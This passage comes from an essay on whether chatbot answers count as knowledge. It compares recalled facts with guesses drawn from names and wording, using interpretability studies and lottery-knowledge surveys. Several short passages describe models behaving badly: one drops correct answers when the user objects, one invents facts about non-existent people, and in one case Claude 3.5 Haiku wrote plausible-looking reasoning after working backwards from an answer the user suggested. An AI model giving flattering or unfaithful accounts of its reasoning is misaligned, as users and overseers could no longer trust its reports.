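The parachute comparison fits some answers but not others. A model that gives "1648" a probability of 0.7 could easily answer wrongly each time it is asked. A model that puts nearly all the probability on "Canberra", however the user phrases the question, could not easily get that answer wrong, even if it invents birthplaces for obscure officials. We might compare this second model to a warehouse of parachutes in identical bags, most of them sound and a few badly packed. A sound parachute could not easily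 have failed, but a jumper choosing blindly could easily have taken a bad one.

The chatbot user did not choose blindly, because she asked about Australia. If she had asked about an obscure official, she might have formed a false belief about him, but not about Canberra. Pritchard can reply that she believed the claim simply because the chatbot said so, and that the same basis would have misled her about the official. That reply is stronger if she can't tell which subjects the model handles well, and the model's fluent style gives her little help. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. But a user who knows that models do well on national capitals has a better basis for her belief than the chatbot's say-so.

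A source can be safe even if it is indifferent to truth. A printing press is indifferent to basketball scores, but readers can rely on it because people correct what goes into it. Pritchard's evidence of indifference is that chatbots usually withdraw a false claim as soon as the user objects, which suggests a different worry. If a model would also withdraw the correct answer "Canberra" when the user says she thought it was Sydney, its final answer depends on her opinion as well as on the texts. The answer it gives after she objects is then less like a newspaper report than its first answer.

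### Errors that many texts share

Training also reproduces mistakes that many texts share. Suppose an encyclopedia gives the wrong birth year for a minor painter and fifty websites copy it. The model is trained on fifty-one reports, but by the calculation for Canberra they are no stronger evidence than one. The voting picture in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* has the same limit. Pooling many people's answers works when their mistakes differ, but usually fails when nearly everyone shares the same bias.

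Suppose 600 of 1,000 independent texts give the right year, and the errors in the other 400 are spread evenly over forty years. The right year then leads each wrong one by 600 to 10. If the 400 had instead all copied the same mistake, the right year would lead by only 600 to 400, and if 200 of the other texts had copied it too, the wrong year would lead. A careful historian would try to trace such copying, but a model's training doesn't always correct for it.

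The defender can reply that newspapers have this problem too. Two papers that print the same agency report are not independent, and if the agency is wrong, both will be. A model that repeats the painter's false birth year is passing on bad testimony about the painter rather than relying on when painters are usually born, so its claim is not a lottery assertion.

This reply does not apply to every true claim. If a popular story about the painter would have spread whether or not it happened, a model that repeats it makes an insensitive claim even if the story is true, because the event did not cause the texts, though they are about the right person. A model's claim is therefore like the newspaper's only if at least some of the reports that influenced the answer depended on the fact, however many reports about the subject the training text contains.

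### Which questions count towards reliability

Anyone who calls a model reliable has to decide which of its answers to count. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and on a simple version, a process's reliability is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, asks which cases should count towards that proportion. Most of his examples are image classifiers, which can do very well on their test images and badly elsewhere. He cites a study in which a classifier recognised vehicles in typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

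If every possible input counts, almost no such system is reliable, so nobody could gain a justified belief by trusting one. Buijsman thinks people plainly can. Treating "believing the classifier about upright buses" as a separate process would avoid the problem, but most accounts of how to classify processes don't separate it, because the user simply believes the output each time. An account that separates processes by every factor that affects accuracy divides them too finely, because one can keep dividing until a process contains only correct answers. For example, adding two numbers is a reliable way to multiply them if only 2 × 2 counts.

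Buijsman proposes keeping the process broad but measuring its reliability over a smaller range of cases with similar contents and inputs. The range must be reasonably large and not selected for the cases the system gets right, and the system's reliability within it must not be accidental. He discusses software that classifies gender from photographs, which was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group it handled worst. On his view, a user can be justified in believing its results for the first group but not for the second.

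Suppose a language model correctly answers 198 of 200 questions about national capitals (99%) and 480 of 800 questions about the birthplaces of minor officials (60%), which is 67.8% overall. Buijsman's approach suggests judging "The capital is Canberra" by the figure for capitals. He would also count questions that the model gets wrong when the correct answer is "Canberra", such as a question about where Australia's parliament meets. Freiman gives another reason for judging by content. He complains that theories of instruments assess the reliability of the device and neglect the proposition it delivers.

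Similarity is harder to judge between questions to a language model than between images, whose pixels can be compared. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What was the capital of Saxe-Lauenburg?" differ by only a few letters and a name, yet far more has been written about Australia. A better measure of similarity might be how many independent texts discuss the subject. The range of similar questions could then be chosen without looking at the results, but users seldom know how many such texts there are.

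Newspapers also vary in reliability by subject, and readers can trust the basketball scores while ignoring the horoscope. They can see from the layout which one they are reading. A chatbot's answers about Canberra and about an obscure official appear in the same window and the same style, so users have to judge from the question how reliable an answer is likely to be.

Buijsman and Pritchard disagree partly about this range. Pritchard considers trust in generative AI as a whole, while Buijsman would look at answers similar to the one being assessed. Pritchard is also concerned with knowledge, which requires more than the justification that concerns Buijsman. A user could therefore be justified in believing the model's answer, "Canberra", as Buijsman's view suggests, without knowing by Pritchard's standard that it is correct.

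### Answers taken from a page

Retrieval, or looking up a document before answering, can make the route from fact to answer shorter and more recent. If the system takes the capital of Equatorial Guinea from an up-to-date government page, its claim can be sensitive to the fact even though the same model's unaided answer was not.

Retrieval can also let a model rely on a report instead of a base rate. If the system finds a page where the dentist Kowalczyk says he was born and grew up in Chicago, the model no longer has to guess from his surname. Kandpal and colleagues found retrieval promising for subjects that few training documents cover, because a model needs less training text about a subject when the search succeeds. Their retrieval systems still did somewhat better on subjects with more documents, so retrieval reduces the problem of rare subjects but doesn't eliminate it.

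The shorter route can still fail. The page may be wrong or out of date, the search may find another dentist with the same name, or the model may misreport what it finds. The answer may also not depend on the page, even if the system cites it. A model might answer "Malabo" from its weights and attach a government page that happens to agree. One could test this by changing the capital named on the page and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the page.

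A user who reads the page is no longer relying on the model alone. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they have independent support for its claims, and a trustworthy page provides that. But a page about the dentist may list his address and opening hours and not his birthplace. If the model adds that he was born in Poland and cites the page, that claim is still based on his surname, despite the citation.

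## Whether a model's answer rests on the particular fact or on a base rate

A language model may correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either by recalling the fact or by relying on a base rate. Many texts describe the life of Lindgren, who wrote *Pippi Longstocking*, and the model may have retained her birthplace from them, which would make "Sweden" a recalled answer, like "Canberra". It may also have picked Sweden only because people with such names usually come from there, which would make it a base-rate answer, like "Poland" for the dentist Kowalczyk.

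The example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which argues that researchers have treated correct answers of both kinds as recall. The paper doesn't discuss lotteries or assertion. But if a single model produces both kinds of answer, some of its flat claims are like the ticket holder's friend's and others are like a newspaper's, so the verdict has to vary from answer to answer.

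### Guesses from names and wording

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences with a fact left out. They reported that its larger version captured facts about as well as a database that software had extracted from text.

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) doubted that such scores measured only memory for facts. They imagine asking a quiz contestant for the native language of the actor Jean Marais. He correctly says French, but Jean is a typical French name, so they ask about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose name sounds Italian, and he says Italian. He has scored 50%, but he seems to have guessed even the correct answer from the name. BERT gave the same two answers. Of the five French-speaking actors in their example, it was right only about Marais, and it gave Albanian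 for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane.

Poerner and her co-authors then removed the questions that a name could give away. They dropped those whose answer appeared in the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they also asked BERT where each part of the name was common, and dropped the question if the correct answer was among its top three guesses. The smaller BERT's average score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The score of a modified BERT that received a code for each person or thing in place of the name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so most of BERT's drop probably came from losing the clues in the names, not from the remaining questions being harder. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports similar falls for several later models designed to hold more facts.

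The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Cao and colleagues studied this "prompt bias" in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021). In an example from Saynova and colleagues, a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in its training text. The model would give this answer for anyone, whereas a guess from a surname uses at least a little information about the person.

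### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four situations in which a model completes a sentence. They collected examples of each for GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion weights) and for two versions of Llama 2 (2023, 7 billion and 13 billion weights).

- Generic language modelling: the model continues the text without supplying a fact, as when GPT-2 XL continued "Nara also enjoyed success in" with "the".
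- Guesswork: the model supplies the right kind of answer, but the answer changes with the wording. GPT-2 XL completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", though the correct answer is Berlin.
- Heuristics recall: the model gives a stable answer that a surface cue can explain. GPT-2 XL made Hirashima Hideyoshi, whom the researchers had invented, a citizen of Japan.
- Exact fact recall: the model gives a stable, correct answer that it has probably memorised, such as "Singapore" for the citizenship of Thomas Ong.

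One test of a model's confidence is to reword the sentence, for example from "was born in" to "is originally from". An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's three most probable completions for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it appears for only one. This measures how stable the answer is across wordings, which can differ from how probable it is for any one of them.

Three filters look for surface cues by flagging an answer if it appears in the subject's name, if the model associates the name with that city or country, or if the model gives the same answer when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the name. The researchers estimate whether a model has memorised a fact from the number of views the subject's Wikipedia page had in 2019, and treat facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 views as unlikely to be memorised. Earlier research had found a strong correlation between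 popularity and memorisation, but page views don't directly measure what a model learned. Thomas Ong's page had 1,418 views, and a model could easily have retained a fact about someone whose page had 900.

The researchers set strict thresholds because they wanted to collect clear examples, not to classify every answer. The GPT-2 XL collection has 8,352 examples of heuristics recall and 1,322 of exact fact recall. Those totals depend on how the researchers searched, so they don't measure how often the model relies on either in ordinary use.

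### Invented names as a test of sensitivity

Saynova and colleagues used subjects that do not exist to get base-rate answers with no recall mixed in. For questions about people, they generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles. They checked that none exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and kept the confident answers that a single type of cue could explain. GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as the citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome", which the researchers attributed to the name, and Canada as the citizenship of "Balo Windhair", which they attributed to the wording.

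Saynova and colleagues' method works as a test of sensitivity, though they don't present it that way. A belief is sensitive if one would not hold it if it were false. We can't change where Lindgren was born to see whether a model's answer changes too, and retraining a large model on altered biographies would be expensive. Inventing a person is much easier. No fact about Hirashima Hideyoshi can have influenced the answer "Japan", so his name and the wording of the sentence must have been enough to produce it. If there were a real man of that name who was a citizen of Brazil and whom the training text never mentioned, the model would still say "Japan". It would also say "Japan" if he were Japanese, and that true answer would be as insensitive as the friend's belief that the ticket lost.

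The test shows what a model does when it has no information about a subject, but it doesn't show that the model ignores such information when it has some. A librarian who guesses that a stranger called Lindgren is Swedish may also know from a biography that Astrid Lindgren was. To find out whether a model relies on the name or on the particular fact, researchers need to ask it about real people whose lives don't fit their names, such as Ceccaldi. If a model gets many such people right, it can't be going by their names. A fair comparison would also match them with people who have been written about a similar amount, because a model might recall the exceptions only when they are famous.

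An invented name can also point to a real person. GPT-2 XL connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, possibly because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Those answers presumably drew on facts in the training text about other people. These were among 1,771 cases in which GPT-2 XL answered confidently about an invented subject and none of the filters found a cue. The researchers conclude that their filters miss some heuristics, so they also use page views to select examples of recall.

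### Correct answers that may not have been recalled

Two well-known studies of how models retrieve facts, by Meng and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues, looked only at correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 correct answers by GPT-2 XL that Meng and colleagues had used. They judged 510 of these likely to rely on heuristics: 335 on the wording, 155 on a person's name and 20 on both. Separately, they found that about 365 answers concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

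These groups overlap, so adding them would count some answers twice. The page-view counts cover 1,181 of the 1,209 answers, which divide as follows.

| Subject's page-view score | A filter found a cue | No filter found a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 |

Only the 478 answers in the last cell, about 40% of the original set, pass both tests. Some of the others may still have been recalled, because a filter shows only that a cue *could* have produced an answer. The name filter checks the ten places that a model most strongly associates with a name, so it would probably flag "Sweden" for Lindgren, though a model may well have memorised where she was born. Some of the 478 may also be guesses. The original set had only one wording for each fact, so the researchers could not test whether the answers were stable. The figures are better evidence that a correct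 answer isn't necessarily a recalled one than they are of how many answers GPT-2 XL recalled.

The researchers also added random noise to the network's representation of the subject and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. For 22 of the 1,209 answers, the probability rose. One recurring case was a sentence saying that someone "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam", so that answer can hardly have depended on the person.

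This test examines each answer directly, so it is better evidence of dependence than page views are. But it can't distinguish recall from a guess based on the name, because noise destroys the information both require.

### Looking inside the network

A transformer language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between words, and others called multilayer perceptrons process the information at each word separately. If recalled answers and base-rate answers come from different parts of the model, researchers could in principle tell them apart even when they are worded identically.

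Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing. They scrambled the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the answer, and then restored the network's internal states one at a time to see which brought the probability back. For exact fact recall in GPT-2 XL, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. This fits earlier researchers' view that the perceptrons there store facts. For heuristics recall, no single place was decisive. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the end of the sentence mattered most. Results for the Llama 2 models were essentially the same.

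In another experiment, the researchers cut the connections that carry information from the name to the end of the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 80% for exact fact recall and 40% for guesswork, but by only 7% for generic text. It made little difference for heuristics recall. This is expected when the answer comes from the wording, but puzzling when it comes from a name, since the name has to affect the answer somehow. When they looked at the name-based answers alone, the probability fell only slightly, and they say explaining this needs further analysis.

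Averages can hide these differences. In a sample with roughly equal parts recall, heuristics and guesswork, causal tracing gave much the same results as for recall alone, although two-thirds of the answers weren't recalled. A study that averages over correct answers could therefore find strong signs of recall even if the model recalled only a minority of them.

A small network trained to identify the situation from the causal-tracing results was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 25%. When tested on 250 examples of each situation from GPT-2 XL, it labelled 225 examples as recall. Of those, 180 (80%) were recall and 28 were heuristics. So even someone who could inspect the language model's internals would sometimes mistake a base-rate answer for a recalled one.

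The success rate may also overstate how well the method works. The subjects in the heuristics examples were all invented, while those in the recall examples were real and fairly well known. The small network may therefore have learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones rather than to detect how a model reached its answer about a familiar person. Cases like Lindgren's matter most, because she is famous and her name fits her birthplace. The selection rules would probably exclude her from both sets, because a filter would remove her from the recall examples and the heuristics examples include only invented people.

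### Signals that a name is familiar

Later experiments on newer models have looked for signs of familiarity with a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

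They found one pattern that was active mostly for known subjects and another that was active mostly for unknown ones, and both worked across all four categories. The pattern for known subjects responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the one for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

These patterns affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for unknown subjects, the smaller Gemma 2 chatbot refused nearly every question, even though they had found the pattern in a version without chatbot training. Strengthening the pattern for known subjects made the chatbot invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The pattern for unknown subjects also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts. The effects were weaker in the larger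 Gemma model and in Llama.

These results suggest that a model can contain information about whether it has anything to recall, just as the ticket holder's friend can say whether she does. But Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have guessed some of the facts about a "known" subject. They also found a pattern related to uncertainty about the answer itself. If it were used to rank one right and one wrong answer from a small Gemma chatbot, the ranking would be correct about 73% of the time, which is well short of reliable enough to decide which answers to trust.

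A name can also be familiar to a model that cannot recall the particular fact. Researchers used the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, which follows a model's computation step by step, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 chatbot model from Anthropic. They found signs that it declines questions by default and that familiar names suppress this tendency. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered basketball, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replied that it could find no definite record of him.

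When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The patterns for familiar names were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently the model recognised Karpathy but had no suitable paper to recall, so it chose one from his field. This was a bad guess rather than a lottery assertion, because few researchers in any field wrote its most famous paper and the answer was therefore unlikely to be true. If the user had asked about someone who did write the paper, the same kind of guess would have been true, and a reader could not have distinguished it from recall. The case also shows why a subject's popularity is an imperfect test of whether a model has memorised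 a given fact.

The evidence from Claude is limited too, because it comes from a handful of prompts and the method traces a "replacement model" that approximates the original. Activating the patterns for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism.

### Answers with more than one source

An answer can depend on several things at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" partly through Texas and partly through a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. A similar mixture seems likely for Lindgren, where the name and the biographies point to the same country.

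What matters for sensitivity is whether the fact contributes enough to change the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives each country a score by adding a contribution from the name to one from the biographies, and then converts the scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. Lindgren's name adds 2 to Sweden's score. The biographies add an amount *b* to whichever country they mention. To keep things simple, let Norway be the only alternative. If the biographies had said that she was born there, the probability of "Norway" would be

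e^b / (e^b + e^2).

With *b* = 4, this is about 0.88, so the model would usually have followed the biographies. With *b* = 1, it is about 0.27, so the model would usually have answered "Sweden" anyway. The biographies contribute to the answer in both cases, but the answer is sensitive, or nearly so, only when *b* = 4.

With the biographies unchanged, the probability of "Sweden" is about 0.998 if *b* is 4 and about 0.95 if *b* is 1. A user who sampled the answer twenty times might notice no difference. Real networks need not simply add information together, but the same problem arises whenever a fact and a base rate support the same answer.

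### Written reasoning and retrieved pages

Most of these experiments test models that answer immediately from their weights. Many chatbots write out their reasoning first, which can help. A model that begins by recalling where Lindgren grew up can then use that information to name the country. But the written steps don't always show what an answer depended on. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out a cosine that it could not calculate, and the user suggested a final answer. The model's written steps looked like a calculation, but it had worked backwards from the user's figure. A chatbot could likewise guess a birthplace from a surname and then write a biography to match.

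Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a page it has been given by altering the page. *From Evidence to Belief* describes a similar experiment. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 73% of a set of science questions correctly without any supporting text and 91.5% with a correct passage. With a passage that supported a wrong answer, it still answered 67.5% correctly. Accuracy would have fallen close to zero if every answer had depended on the passage, so the model evidently had another source for many of its answers, presumably its training.

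Mathematical word problems gave a very different result. GPT-4o solved 24% of them unaided, 97% with a correct explanation and only 16.5% with a false one, so most of its correct answers when given a correct explanation depended on that text. How much a supplied page affects the same model's answer therefore varies with the question.

The experiment also included passages whose supposed authors had reached the right answer by guessing or from a vague memory. GPT-4o got 88% of the science questions right with these passages, compared with 73% unaided. If a web page says that the dentist Kowalczyk was born in Poland only because its writer guessed from his surname, a model that copies the page is responding to a statement about the man himself. But its answer still depends only on the base rate behind the writer's guess.

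### A verdict for each answer

The experiments support the view that some of a model's flat claims are lottery assertions and others are not. If two models wrote the same true sentence about Lindgren, the knowledge norm could permit one claim and forbid the other. The high-probability norm would permit both or neither if the evidence made them equally probable, so someone who accepts that norm has little reason to care whether a model relied on the particular fact or on a base rate.

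On some theories of knowledge, whether a model knows a fact depends heavily on how it reached the answer. Fierro and colleagues discuss Linda Zagzebski's account, on which knowledge has to come from an act of intellectual virtue and not by accident. In her example, a conscientious judge convicts the wrong man because someone has fabricated the evidence, but the real killer has secretly taken his place, so the right man goes to prison. The judge acted well, but his good judgement doesn't explain why the outcome was correct. Fierro and colleagues proposed distinguishing recall from guessing as one way to apply this account, and they mention research by Biran and colleagues that excluded any fact a model could still predict without critical parts of the input. They regard this as a step in the right direction, but they think excluding every lucky answer would require looking more closely at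 how the model works.

A critic can accept the mixed view of models and still argue that users should be equally cautious about all flat answers, since users can't scramble a name or trace the network to find out which kind they have received. A defender can reply that base-rate answers may be rare in practice because most people ask about well-documented subjects. These experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they don't measure how often people receive base-rate answers in ordinary use. Most of the detailed results also come from models that were small or already old by 2026. Larger models probably retain more facts about more people, which should make recall more common, but millions of people have names that suggest a birthplace and no biography for a model to learn from.

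## Whether people demand more than high odds from speakers and machines

The lottery argument starts from the reaction that it sounds wrong to say "your ticket lost" when you know only the odds. Philosophers mostly reported their own reactions and assumed that other people shared them. Since 2013, experimenters have given lottery stories to more than a thousand people, nearly always asking whether a character *knows* that a ticket lost. This tests a premise of the argument, but only one of the experiments tested whether people object to the remark itself.

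### Odds compared with a news report

*Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries* (Turri and Friedman, 2013) reports five online experiments with participants in the United States. In one, 143 people each read one of three stories about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her lottery ticket lost.

- Odds: Ellen missed the news, but she remembers from a statistics class that a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning.
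- News: Ellen watches her usual newscaster report a completely different winning number.
- News with odds: Ellen watches the report, remembers that a newscaster has a 1 in 10 million chance of misreporting the number, and draws her conclusion on that basis.

Participants then chose whether Ellen "knows" or "only believes" that her ticket lost. When she had only the odds, 20% chose "knows", compared with 80% when she had the news and 66% when she had both. In DeRose's newspaper example, a belief based on the report was more likely to be wrong than one based on the odds. Here two of the stories have the same chance of error, yet people still credit Ellen with knowledge far more often when she has heard a result.

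Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017), in *Lottery judgments*, found much the same reluctance to attribute knowledge on the basis of odds. Their second survey, with 168 valid participants, concerned Harry, who correctly believes that his ticket lost. Only 19% of answers credited him with knowledge. They also varied the odds. When Harry had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a raffle, 14% of participants said he knew he had lost, and when his chance was 1 in 10^80, 17% did. The difference is not significant, which supports the philosophers' claim that no increase in the odds will turn such a belief into knowledge. Two of the researchers had expected longer odds to matter, because students in their classes seemed to change their minds when they heard extreme odds. They now suspect that they influenced the students unintentionally.

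In the cases about news reports, Turri and Friedman asked whether Ellen knew, but Ebert and colleagues asked only whether Harry was *justified* in believing that he had lost. So the evidence that people attribute knowledge based on a report but not on the odds comes from Turri and Friedman, who found the gap again in another experiment (89% against 27%).

### Justified belief without knowledge

Both teams found that most people think the odds do justify belief. In Turri and Friedman's first experiment, a shopper named Lois turns down a lottery ticket, saying she won't buy a losing one, and the ticket does lose. Only 9% of 45 participants said she knew the ticket was a loser, but 80% said she was justified in believing it.

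In the first survey by Ebert and colleagues, 83% of respondents said that Harry was justified when he had only the odds, compared with 96% when he had watched the news. Judgements of justification also became more common as the lottery grew, from 82% for the raffle to 97% for the lottery with odds of 1 in 10^80.

These figures are awkward for Martin Smith, one of the three researchers, who holds that odds alone do not justify believing that a ticket lost. Philosophers who share his view usually admit that it is counterintuitive, and some think people who react differently are confused. Jonathan Sutton, for instance, suggested that people say the ticket holder is justified in believing that the ticket lost because they don't distinguish this from believing that it probably lost.

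Ebert and colleagues tested the suggestion by asking one group first whether Harry was justified in believing that the ticket was *very likely* to have lost, and then whether Jennifer, who owned it with him, was justified in believing that it *had* lost. If the suggestion were right, the first question should have made people more reluctant to call Jennifer's belief justified. It had no significant effect, although participants did distinguish the two beliefs, since 94% accepted Harry's on the odds alone.

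A defender of Smith could say that participants used "justified" loosely. Friedman and Turri, in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, note that some philosophers identify justification with a kind of blamelessness, and nobody would blame Harry for believing that he lost. But if most people use "justified" to mean blameless in this sense, a justification norm that follows ordinary usage would permit lottery assertions.

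### Explanations of the denial

Turri and Friedman used their stories to test several explanations of why people deny knowledge from odds. The figures for justification count against the explanation that people think the belief is unjustified. Other responses count against the explanation that people deny knowledge whenever there is some chance of error. Of those who read the story about the news and the odds, 90% agreed that Ellen's ticket might have won, and most still said that she knew it had lost. Among participants who accepted a chance of error, 14% credited her with knowledge from the odds and 63% from either kind of news.

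Gilbert Harman's explanation was that the odds have no explanatory connection with the ticket's losing. If so, people should be more willing to say Ellen knows her ticket will lose when she learns of something that would make it lose. To test this, Turri and Friedman wrote a story in which the local mafia has rigged the lottery, leaving anyone outside the mafia a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. Only 14% said that Ellen knew, compared with 27% for an ordinary lottery, and the difference was not significant.

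Later results were more favourable to Harman. Friedman and Turri gave 155 people nearly the same story but stated which part of the information had convinced Ellen. 14% said she knew when the odds had convinced her, and 35% said so when the rigging had. In the earlier version, the words "on that basis" came straight after the odds, so many readers may have thought she was relying on the odds. Ebert and colleagues also found a small rise, from about 16% to 24%, when Harry had read about a mafia plot. None of these studies found that a majority credited the ticket holder with knowledge.

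Turri and Friedman proposed that habit explains part of the reaction. "You never know" is a cliché about lotteries, and New York's state lottery has used it as a slogan. To test this, they gave participants a story about Stan, a statistician, who repays Abigail with a ten-dollar bill and tells her that its serial number is 99.999999% certain to lose if she plays it in the lottery. Abigail answers flatly that the number will not win, and she is right. Half of the participants said that she knew this. In a matching story, it was equally certain that the number was not Barack Obama's mobile phone number, and 63% said that she knew that.

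In a second pair of stories, which described the two coincidences as equally likely and used Brad Pitt's phone number, the figures were 35% and 49%. Both differences are modest. In both experiments, fewer people accepted a chance of error for the phone number than for the lottery, although Stan had given them no reason to. So habit may not fully explain the gap.

The model's claim that a woman was not born on 3 March is more like Abigail's claim about the phone number than like "your ticket lost", since there is no stock phrase about birthdays. If people judged the birthday and phone number claims alike, about half would say that a speaker could know such a thing from the odds. That is a much weaker reaction than the one the lottery argument relies on.

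### Evidence about a group and evidence about one item

Friedman and Turri think people also have a more general distrust of conclusions about one item drawn from facts about its group. Mock trials provide older evidence of this. In an experiment by Gary Wells, a bus had killed a dog and no one had seen it happen. Some participants learned that 80% of the buses in town belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Others learned that an attendant had logged the bus as blue, and that 80% of such entries were correct. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at 80%, but only those told about the log tended to hold the company liable.

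However, people are more willing to find a company liable when the odds are higher. Ebert and colleagues describe a follow-up by Wright and colleagues in which 30% of mock jurors found the company liable when its liability was 80% likely on the bare statistics, and 63% did when it was 99.9% likely. In that respect, people treat liability more like justified belief than like knowledge.

Friedman and Turri looked for the same distrust in judgements about knowledge. They told 365 people about a spider plant, an ancient bowl or a French beret. In each case, a character correctly concluded that the item had some property. The evidence made this 99% likely, and it was either a test or expert opinion on that particular item or a statistic about items of that kind.

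| Item | Said the character knew, from evidence about the item | Said the character knew, from evidence about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Spider plant | 68% | 49% |
| French beret | 61% | 42% |
| Ancient bowl | 46% | 52% |

The plant and the beret fit the hypothesis, but the bowl does not. Friedman and Turri suggest that the experts' opinion about the bowl was too vague to count as direct evidence.

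More people said the characters knew something from group evidence here than in most of the lottery ticket stories, although the odds were far worse. Forty-two percent also said that a woman who had "considered the odds" knew that a dancing bear was real and not a person in costume, compared with 74% when she had looked carefully. So distrust of group evidence can't be the only reason people deny knowledge about tickets.

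### Whether Janice should say it

Turri later asked about assertion directly. Each of 209 participants read a story about Janice, who is asked either whether her lottery ticket is a loser or whether her French beret contains "lidinium" fibres. She does some research and finds a figure of 99%, either for all such items or for hers in particular. Unlike the earlier stories, these did not reveal the answer. Participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including whether Janice "should say" that the ticket is a loser or that the beret contains lidinium. They also estimated how likely this was to be true. The table gives the average ratings.

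| Janice's evidence | Likelihood | "It's true" | "She should say" it | "She knows" it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of all tickets lose | 98.2% | 3.58 | 3.84 | 3.24 |
| Her numbers are 99% likely to lose | 98.0% | 4.51 | 5.06 | 4.62 |
| 99% of French berets contain lidinium | 95.7% | 4.96 | 5.58 | 4.75 |
| Her beret is 99% likely to contain it | 97.5% | 5.88 | 6.00 | 5.55 |

The row for ticket statistics is the only direct test of a lottery assertion among these experiments. The 50 participants gave an average answer of 3.84, but their answers varied enough that this is statistically indistinguishable from the neutral point of 4, which was also the most common answer. This is a much milder verdict than Dudman's or Williamson's. Still, participants were less willing to agree that Janice should make the assertion based on ticket statistics than on the other three kinds of evidence, so there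 is some reaction to explain.

Participants may have thought Janice shouldn't say the ticket was a loser because they would not have said so themselves. They put the chance that it was a loser at 98%, but on the whole did not agree that "it's true" that it was. Williamson's version of the case avoids this problem because the ticket has lost. Turri and Friedman also used a losing ticket in their experiments, and had Abigail make the flat assertion aloud, but they asked participants only whether she *knew*. In the experiments described here, participants who learned that the ticket had lost were never asked whether the speaker was right to say so.

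Turri found that people's ratings of whether Janice knows correlated closely with their ratings of truth and of what she should say. Those two ratings together accounted for 61% of the variation in knowledge ratings, and ratings of her evidence added nothing significant. A defender of the knowledge norm would expect judgements of knowledge and assertion to correlate, but the correlation doesn't show which judgement depends on the other. In every row of the table, the average for "should say" is also higher than the average for "knows". If participants used the scale the same way for both, some of them thought Janice should say something she did not know.

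The beret case makes it harder to extend the lottery argument to base rates in general. Janice has learned nothing about her own beret, yet most people agreed that she should say it contains lidinium. They may have thought of berets as a manufactured kind, so that one without the fibre would need an explanation, whereas a winning ticket would not. The dentist Kowalczyk seems to fall between the beret and the ticket, since it would take little to explain why a man with a Polish surname was born in Chicago. But these results give little reason to assume that people would object to "He was born in Poland" as they object to "your ticket lost".

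In a fair lottery, a "statistical analysis" of Janice's numbers can add nothing to the general odds. Yet people rated her knowledge and her right to speak more highly when the story presented the figure as a fact about her own ticket (see the rows for evidence about a particular item). They may have imagined an unfair lottery. If they did not, the description changed their judgement merely by sounding specific, and a fluent sentence about a named person could have the same effect when only a base rate supports it.

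### May she, should she, and is she to blame

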